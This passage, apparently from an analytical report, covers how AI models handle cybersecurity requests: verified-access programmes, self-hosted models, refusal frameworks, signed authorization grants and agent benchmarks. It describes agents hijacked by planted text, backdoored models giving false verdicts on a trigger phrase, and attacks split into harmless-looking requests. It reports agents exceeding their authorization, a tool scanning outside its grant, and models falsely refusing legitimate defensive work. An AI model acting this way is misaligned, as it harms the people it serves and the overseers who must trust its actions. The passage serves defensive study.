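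The tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. They don't cover Haiku 5.5, so an agent that uses it for quick triage is still subject to the ordinary cyber filter after its company is approved. They also don't list Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, the models that take over when Opus 5.5 declines a request, so a new member's fallback model may be no more permissive than before.

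Approval can also change what data the provider keeps. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. During an intrusion, that data could include customers' records and working passwords. OpenAI handles data retention separately, and Daybreak approval doesn't change it.

### Switching access on for an agent

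Approval alone usually has no effect on an agent's requests. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the controls start switched off. An owner of the company's API account has to enable the tier for a specific project other than the default one, then wait up to about 15 minutes. The agent then needs a key from that project and a model that the approval covers.

Requests to OpenAI's models may also need to include a field called `access_programs.cyber`, which specifies which safeguards to apply, for example `daybreak_blue`. If a developer leaves it out, earlier models use the highest tier available to the project, but GPT-6.1 Terra uses standard safeguards. An agent that worked without the field could therefore start meeting refusals after a switch to Terra. Reduced refusals on Terra also require OpenAI's Responses API, because the older Chat Completions interface doesn't support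 them for that model.

Anthropic's API customers assign their tier to a workspace other than the default, and the agent has to send its requests from there. Until 15 December 2026, the only API keys Defense Access accepts are those that expire within seven days. After that date it will accept no API keys, and agents will need a method described in Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, in which the customer's own login system confirms the agent's identity and Anthropic issues a token that expires within minutes.

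Short-lived tokens make sense because a stolen key to a less restricted model would be valuable to a criminal. But they tie the agent to the company's login system, which an intruder may well attack. If the team has to shut that system down during an incident, the agent could lose access to its model within minutes.

One test request can't show whether the set-up works. OpenAI warns that neither an ordinary reply from Terra nor a refusal shows whether Daybreak is on. A better check would be to send the same malware samples several times each with reduced refusals on and off. If the two sets of results look alike, either the setting isn't reaching OpenAI or the tier doesn't help with that work.

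Users can also lose access after it has been granted. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and told those users to apply again, without promising to approve them.

### Firms that defend other companies

Small organisations often pay an outside firm to watch their systems. If that firm runs the agent, its verified access may not cover the work. OpenAI bars the use of Daybreak for customer-facing traffic and for security services sold to others, and directs such firms to a separate partner programme. Approved partners can build the models into their services, according to Cyber Daily.

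Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service. In what it calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and customers receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. By December, Anthropic had also opened applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but it wasn't yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts.

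An unattended agent doesn't fit neatly into these categories. If a security firm's agent isolates a client's laptop at 3:05 a.m. and no employee looks at the case until morning, that doesn't match the description of a managed service, because nobody reviewed the work first. It might count as a product, but the firm should ask Anthropic well before an incident. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme, which would presumably also end the firm's reduced refusals for its own network.

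### Complaints from applicants and approved users

Security researchers have complained that models behave inconsistently even after verification. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that the same request could get a detailed answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal on another. The article dates from July, before Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's three tiers, and gives no counts, but OpenAI's own figures make the complaint believable. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only approved customers could use, failed to complete more than four in ten of the advanced requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that researchers had encountered persistent refusals from it.

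Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for an agent than for a person. When a model refuses a question it answered the day before, a researcher remembers the earlier answer, but an agent that starts each case in a new conversation doesn't. A team that tested each sample only once may also have missed the refusals.

Other users object to the application process itself. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on ./techtipsy, describes how a developer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it from making the change. He objected to waiting several working days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. His post is evidence of what puts people off applying, but not of how well the programme works for those who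 get in. In early October, Anthropic's target for a decision was seven business days, and by December it had come down to two days for Defense Access.

### What it takes to run an open-weight model

A company that runs its own model needs no approval, but it needs graphics processors with enough memory to hold the model's parameters. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions multiplied by the bytes used to store each one.

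A model with 700 billion parameters needs about 700 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. A server with eight processors of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB, which leaves about 430 GB for the investigations in progress. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs 1,400 GB and does not fit on that server. At half a byte it needs only 350 GB, but this much compression can make a model less accurate, so the team has to test the compressed version rather than rely on published scores for the original.

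The remaining memory limits how many cases the agent can work on at once, since the model stores working data for every token in every open conversation. A server that can handle one long investigation may stall when an intrusion produces 20. The company also needs a spare, because if its only server failed, it would have no model.

Cisco Talos warns that buying graphics processors can take months and that most security teams don't employ people who can run a model. Someone has to update the software, repair faults at night and test each new release on real malware. The model's server is also a target during an intrusion. If it shares a network with office computers, an intruder could shut it down or use it, so it should be on a separate network.

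Managed hosting lets customers avoid buying hardware. Companies such as Baseten and Together AI run a model the customer chooses, without adding their own refusals. Cisco Talos says that this requires dedicated capacity, which is often scarce, and that shared capacity can bring back the filters and data sharing the customer wanted to avoid.

Apart from fewer refusals, the main advantage of running models on a company's own machines is that the evidence never leaves them. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security firm Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues use hosted models mostly for reverse engineering. They look for new vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems, because an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The laptop team would have a similar reason to use a local model for a log full of passwords that still work.

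The model also stays the same until the company replaces it. A provider can adjust a filter overnight and invalidate last month's tests.

The company does have to trust whoever made the model. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, flaws that their makers insert for later use. A backdoored model might behave normally until a certain phrase appears in a log and then report the intrusion as harmless. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because they wouldn't contain the phrase. Cutting the server off from the internet stops a model from sending evidence out, but it can't prevent a false verdict, which a second model from a different maker might catch.

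Models that strangers have modified to remove refusals need even more care. The team has to trust whoever modified the model as well as its maker, and the change can make the model worse at some tasks, as Li and colleagues found with Gemma.

### How much capability a company gives up

Some commentators think the gap between open and closed models is now small. Cisco Talos says, without giving figures, that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* estimates that American companies' lead is only a few months. It cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos had found. If that result holds more widely, a security team could close part of the gap with better software around the model.

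In the CyberDualEval results from autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, and the three open-weight models succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check. The gap of 14 to 19 percentage points is only a rough comparison because the requests were different. Building an exploit is usually harder than explaining a flaw, so the open-weight models might do better on safe requests, and Opus 5.5 may have accepted the easier ones.

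Refusals can matter more than this gap. The hosted model finishes more work only if (1 − r) × h is greater than s, where r is the share of requests it refuses, h is its success rate on the rest, and s is the success rate of a self-hosted model that never refuses. Opus 5.5 refused about 62% of the safe requests, so it completed just under 30% of the total. If a self-hosted model completed 60%, verified access would have to reduce Opus 5.5's refusal rate to below about 23% for Opus 5.5 to complete more.

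This assumes Opus 5.5 would do equally well on the requests it now refuses. Anthropic's description of its programme doesn't give a refusal rate for approved users, so a team has to measure r itself. The answer also depends heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra almost never refused to analyse source code, even without special access, so a company whose agent mainly reads code may not need either arrangement.

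### A powerful agent without the provider's safeguards

A defensive agent may have permission to read every employee's files and disconnect any machine. If an attacker hijacks such an agent with planted text, an open-weight model may follow instructions that a hosted model would have refused. A company that runs its own model also loses the provider's monitoring, such as OpenAI's checks on whether an agent is following its instructions.

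Verified access carries some of the same risk. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards are more dangerous than ordinary ones because people may misuse them and the models may act against their instructions. It advises customers to isolate the agent from sensitive production systems and the open internet, specify which systems it may access, and review its actions before they take effect.

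An incident-response agent can't follow all of that advice, because isolating a laptop means acting on the production network. But the company can let a separate agent, one that never reads the malware, isolate laptops. An attacker who fools the agent that reads the malware can still cause a wrong verdict, but doesn't gain control of the network.

### A shared model for an industry

Few hospitals or small banks could afford the hardware on their own. Cisco Talos suggests that an industry could pay for one model together, an idea it calls "collective inference". Many industries already have centres where competitors share warnings about attacks. Such a centre could also run a model with few restrictions, under rules its members write, and perhaps tune it to the threats they face.

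Cisco Talos calls this its most speculative option and identifies two problems. The members would have to agree on what the model may do, and in an attack on the whole industry they would all need the same machines at once. Suppose 60 hospitals share capacity for ten investigations at a time, which is enough on a normal night. If one piece of ransomware hits 40 of them and each investigation takes an hour, the last ten hospitals wait three hours to start, longer than the faster intruder in the earlier example needed to reach the servers.

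Members would also be sending evidence of their own breaches to the shared service, and competitors and regulators might want to see it. Members would need to agree in advance on who can read that evidence and how soon the centre deletes it.

| Option | Preparation | Refusals that remain | Who handles the evidence | Capability | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access for defence | Days or longer, plus set-up | Most offensive requests, some false refusals, all safeguards outside cybersecurity | The provider | Strong hosted models; at OpenAI, not the newest with reduced refusals | The provider |
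| Verified access for offensive work | Weeks or longer | Fewer, though some bans apply to everyone | The provider | Strongest hosted and specialised models | The provider |
| Open-weight model on the company's machines | Months if it has to buy hardware | Only those the model learned in training | The company | The best open-weight model that fits | The company |
| Open-weight model with managed hosting | Depends on available capacity | The same, plus possible filters on shared capacity | The host | The same | The company, within the host's terms |
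| Shared industry model | Long, because members must first agree | Those the members choose | The shared centre | Possibly tuned to the industry, but slow in a wide attack | The members |

### Who should have the final say

One reason to leave control with the provider is that it can compare requests from thousands of accounts, which a single company can't see. It may notice that a supposed hospital is sending the same attack code as a known criminal group. The provider's rules also stay in place if an intruder or a dishonest employee takes over a company's systems and rewrites the company's own rules. Finally, the people an attack would harm usually have no contract with either the company or the provider, so it helps if someone other than the company weighs their interests.

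Providers also want to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that restricting its strongest model to a small group gave that group time to fix flaws before attackers had a similar one. Schneier on Security regards a lead of a few months as too short to justify the controls. But a few months is enough time to fix a lot of software, so the objection is stronger against permanent restrictions than against temporary ones.

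Cisco Talos argues that the organisation should have the final say, which it calls "operational sovereignty". The company's managers know who owns the laptop, who authorized the investigation and what harm a delay would do, whereas the provider has to guess from a prompt and an application form. The argument is strongest for tasks that affect nobody else, such as explaining a script found on the company's own machine, and weaker for building exploits, which can be stolen and used against others.

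A company that relies on a provider also depends on the provider's government, and it can lose a model even if it has verified access. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

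A model on the company's own server would have kept running, but governments can restrict self-hosted models too. Sherman argues against proposals to ban Chinese models from the United States, pointing out that a ban would have denied Hugging Face the model it used to defend itself. An American company whose fallback is a Chinese model should therefore also test one from another country.

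## Deciding which security requests to refuse

Verified access and self-hosting help a company cope with a model developer's refusals. The developer has to decide what to refuse, and a rule that lets the laptop agent get its script explained shouldn't also help the person who wrote the script. The developer can base the decision on what the requester says the work is for, what the request would technically accomplish, or verified facts about the requester and the target.

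### What the requester says

Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and authorization, though they accept that users rarely state their intent plainly. They suggest training models on past false refusals and letting them consider more of the conversation. That could help in the laptop case, where the alert and the log searches are some evidence that the request is part of an investigation. But an attacker can write a similar history, and somebody still has to decide which past refusals were false.

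In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't reliably infer intent from a request. They compared two prompts that both asked for files likely to contain passwords to be copied and the audit logs then deleted. Only the introductions differed, yet three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other. The refused prompt apparently announced a malicious purpose, and refusing it was reasonable because few people confess to an attack they aren't planning. The models should have refused the other prompt too, because it asked for the same thing and a stated purpose is a poor reason to help.

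An agent's claim to be authorized is especially weak evidence. Anyone can make it, and *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* points out that intruders have already obtained help from models this way. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked in that study to explain why it had helped with a test, it asked to see proof of authorization, but the paper notes that a user could easily forge a document. Honest defenders may gain little from the claim either, since requests with authorization wording were refused more often in Campbell's data.

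### Weighing the content of a request

Linder and colleagues propose that developers ignore a request's stated purpose and rate the request on five dimensions. To develop these dimensions, security experts wrote prompts ranging from harmless to malicious and rated each one. They then looked for pairs of prompts with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different decisions, and revised the dimensions until they found no other obvious pairs.

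The table applies the dimensions to two requests from earlier examples. In one, the agent asks its model to explain the laptop's script. In the other, it has changed a stolen backup password and asks for help finding copies of the old one on the company's servers. The ratings are illustrative.

| Dimension | Explain the script | Find the old password |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out | Minimal | Meaningful |
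| Offensive risk: the harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity: the expertise the answer demonstrates | Practitioner, about 3–10 years' experience | Apprentice, about 1–3 years |
| Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve a defender's security | Moderate | Moderate |
| Expected frequency: how often legitimate users ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

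A developer then chooses a policy. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit, so the model would explain the script but refuse to look for the password. Only the most permissive policy allows requests rated almost the same as the password search.

Rating individual requests is an improvement on banning topics. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put a request to make a program start automatically in the same category whether it concerns a Windows computer or a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common, and the Cisco one as medium-risk and quite uncommon, so a developer could have a model answer the first and refuse the second.

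Written ratings also let other people check a decision. The paper rates one example as low risk and moderate benefit, but its table shows the strictest policy refusing it, which contradicts the rule described in the text. An outsider couldn't spot such a contradiction if the boundary existed only in a model's training.

The ratings can still be wrong, and experts disagree about them. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend using real traffic data. They have no automatic way to rate requests, and a provider would need one to handle millions of them. Explaining the laptop's script might also reveal a new and dangerous technique. The request would then deserve a higher risk rating, but nobody could know that before the script was analysed.

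The framework also applies to each prompt separately, so an attacker can split an attack into requests that each look harmless. Irregular, the company where most of the researchers work, calls checks on individual requests "necessary but not sufficient".

Linder and colleagues suggest an extension that matters particularly for agents. A model would treat advice differently from action, so it might explain how to search servers for a password but decline to run the search. This would reduce the risk from a hijacked agent, but when an agent is running unattended, no person would be available to carry out the instructions.

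### Authorization that software can check

A provider can't tell from the content of the request whether the password search is legitimate, because an intruder on the same network would want the same thing. The difference is whether the company has permitted the search. The provider could check this if the request came with a grant, which is a short digital document that lists what the agent may do and carries a cryptographic signature. Changing a single character of the grant would make the signature invalid.

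dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, specifies such a grant for AI agents that test systems by attacking them. The table adapts the main fields to the password search.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's security office | An agent writing its own permission |
| Agent | The one repairing the backups | Another program using the grant |
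| Case and responsible person | Case 4127, the security lead | Actions that nobody answers for |
| Systems | Twelve named servers | A search of anybody else's machines |
| Strongest action allowed | Read settings files | Changing or deleting files |
| Start and expiry | 03:00 to 07:00 | Use the following week |
| One-time number | A long random number | Somebody resending a copied grant |

Ordinary software should check the signature and every field, then pass the result to the model separately from the conversation, so that neither the user nor a malicious file can alter it. The harness should apply the same limits before it runs a tool call. Under dos Santos's rule, the agent's reasoning can narrow the grant during a task but never widen it.

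The company that owns the servers should issue the grant, since it decides who may search them. *Binding Agent ID* describes a similar arrangement, in which the owner proves their identity on the spot before the system signs the agent's credential.

The credential in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) also names the task, its scope and an expiry time. The security lead may be asleep when an attack starts, so a company would have to sign credentials for common emergencies in advance, or let its own software issue them under rules a person has approved.

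The provider also needs to know that the signer controls the servers. A company can prove that it controls a public website's domain name, but thousands of private networks use the same internal addresses, such as 10.0.0.5, so an outsider can't tell whose machine an address belongs to. A provider could instead verify the company once, as existing programmes do, record the key that checks its signatures, and hold it responsible for what it signs. A criminal who passed that check could still sign a grant for machines he had broken into.

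What happens after a theft depends on what the thief takes:

- **A copy of the grant.** If the grant works for anyone who holds it, the thief can use it until it expires. *Provable Authority* (2026) avoids this by tying permission to a temporary key, which the agent must prove it holds. A grant copied from a log would then be useless.
- **Control of the agent's machine.** The intruder can use the grant and the key together, but only on the twelve servers, only to read settings, and only until 07:00. The company can end this sooner by adding the grant to a list of cancelled ones, provided that the provider checks the list.
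- **The signing key.** The intruder can now write new grants, so the company has to cancel the key and every grant signed with it. It should keep this key away from the network that the agent defends.

In dos Santos's tool, NeuroSploit, the same secret both signs and checks grants, so anyone who steals it from the harness can forge permission. Dos Santos recommends replacing it with a private key that stays with the client and signs grants, and a public key that can only check them.

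A sound grant is also useless if the software fails to enforce it. In dos Santos's tests, NeuroSploit detected altered and expired grants and rejected one signed with the wrong key. But when the main target was outside the grant, the tool began scanning it anyway and logged the start of the job as allowed.

Even a correct check covers only the request. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) treats the link between an approved request and what the agent then executes as an open problem. An agent could get approval to search for one password and then collect every password it finds.

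Grants also suit some requests better than others. A search of twelve named servers is of little use elsewhere, but an exploit written for an authorized test may work on anybody's server. A developer could therefore have the model use different evidence for different requests. The model would judge low-risk requests by their content alone, so the laptop agent would get its explanation without credentials. It would require a valid grant for riskier actions on named systems, and it would refuse a few requests, such as writing ransomware, from everyone. It could also refuse a requester who admits a malicious purpose, but claiming a good purpose would not get a request approved that the model would otherwise refuse.

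### Agents that refuse too rarely

Developers need agents that help defenders but also refuse when they should. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, from researchers at Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, examines agents that fail to refuse. It divides targets into three groups. Agents should always help with obvious practice systems and always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. For any other target, the agent should judge from context by inspecting details such as the target's security certificate and page content.

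The researchers built 29 challenges around websites in the four forbidden areas and ran eight models in OpenAI's Codex harness. Twenty challenges had planted flaws, which appeared both on bare practice pages and inside realistic copies of the organisations' sites. In the other nine, the agent had to explore a real website and plan a security test without attacking anything. Each model attempted every challenge five times.

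| Model | Refused bare practice pages at a real organisation's address | Refused realistic sites | Refused to plan a test of a real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
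| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports in its conference abstract that six of the eight models refused 0% of the time, but its detailed results for the realistic sites show only three models at exactly 0%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused every harmless practice page and wrongly agreed to test every realistic site. The prompts also differed between the two sets, so the reversal can't be attributed to the sites alone. The researchers wanted agents to inspect a realistic site, recognise it as real and then refuse, which happened in 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 runs, but had inspected the site first in only 13 of them.

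Failure to recognise a real site doesn't fully explain the low refusal rates. The researchers showed each model the start of its own runs on real websites and asked whether each site was real or a test. Individual models correctly answered "real" in 44% to 98% of cases, yet almost every run had gone ahead.

Some of this compliance may have been harmless. An honest tester would also plan a test and submit it for approval, though the researchers reply that a person or a less cautious model could carry out the plan. Their rule for critical systems is too broad to use unchanged, because it would stop a hospital from using an agent to test its own website, even with a valid grant. The results are also dated, since the Claude, GPT and Gemini models all have successors, and most of the closed models in CyberDualEval refused every risky request.

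### Why both error rates belong together

A developer can eliminate either error by accepting the other. Suppose a model receives 1,000 security requests, of which 990 are legitimate and 10 are harmful:

| Model's behaviour | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 10 | 99% |
| Refuses everything | 990 | 0 | 1% |
| Refuses half at random | 495 | 5 | 50% |
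| Refuses 10% of legitimate and 90% of harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 90% |

A test of only harmful requests would give the top score to a model that refuses everything, while a test of only legitimate requests would favour one that answers everything. Overall accuracy would also favour the model that answers everything, because harmful requests are rare. Neither model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones.

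Subtracting the refusal rate for legitimate requests from the rate for harmful ones gives 80 percentage points for the last model and zero for the other three. On CyberDualEval's requests to demonstrate a flaw, the same calculation gives 9 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and minus 17 for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused a larger share of the safe requests than of the risky ones.

The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and legitimate requests can't replace the two rates. A model that refuses all harmful requests and 20% of legitimate ones scores 80, and so does a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and no legitimate ones. A hospital investigating an intrusion would prefer the second model, while a provider worried about a catastrophic attack might prefer the first.

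### Testing the whole agent

A good test for a defensive agent would use two matched tasks. In the first, the agent is asked to search the twelve servers with a valid grant. The second is identical except that the grant has expired or the servers belong to another company. The agent should complete the first task and refuse the second. This would also test "authorization sensitivity", one of three measures Campbell and colleagues propose, alongside false refusals and the effect on later work.

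The test should record whether the result was full help, partial help, a refusal by the model or a block by the provider, which are the four outcomes used by Yang and colleagues. It should also record the recovery times and false completions that a team would log in daily use, and count harmful help across the whole task, not answer by answer.

The test also has to include conversation history. Yang and colleagues examined 105 replies in which a model refused a question after a longer conversation, though it had answered the same question when asked directly. In 57 of them, the model referred to something said earlier. It did so in only 14 of the 298 replies that remained full answers. The comparison doesn't prove that the history caused the refusals, but it is a good reason to test the agent with real logs and earlier findings already in its conversation.

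An agent that gets past every refusal may still do more than its owner allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressures than under instructions planted by an attacker. They exceeded it in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the person they worked for before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not have caused the difference, because more cautious agents may also ask more often. A test should therefore record both whether the agent asks and whether it stays within its permission. Some runs should leave the agent's questions unanswered, as can happen at night.
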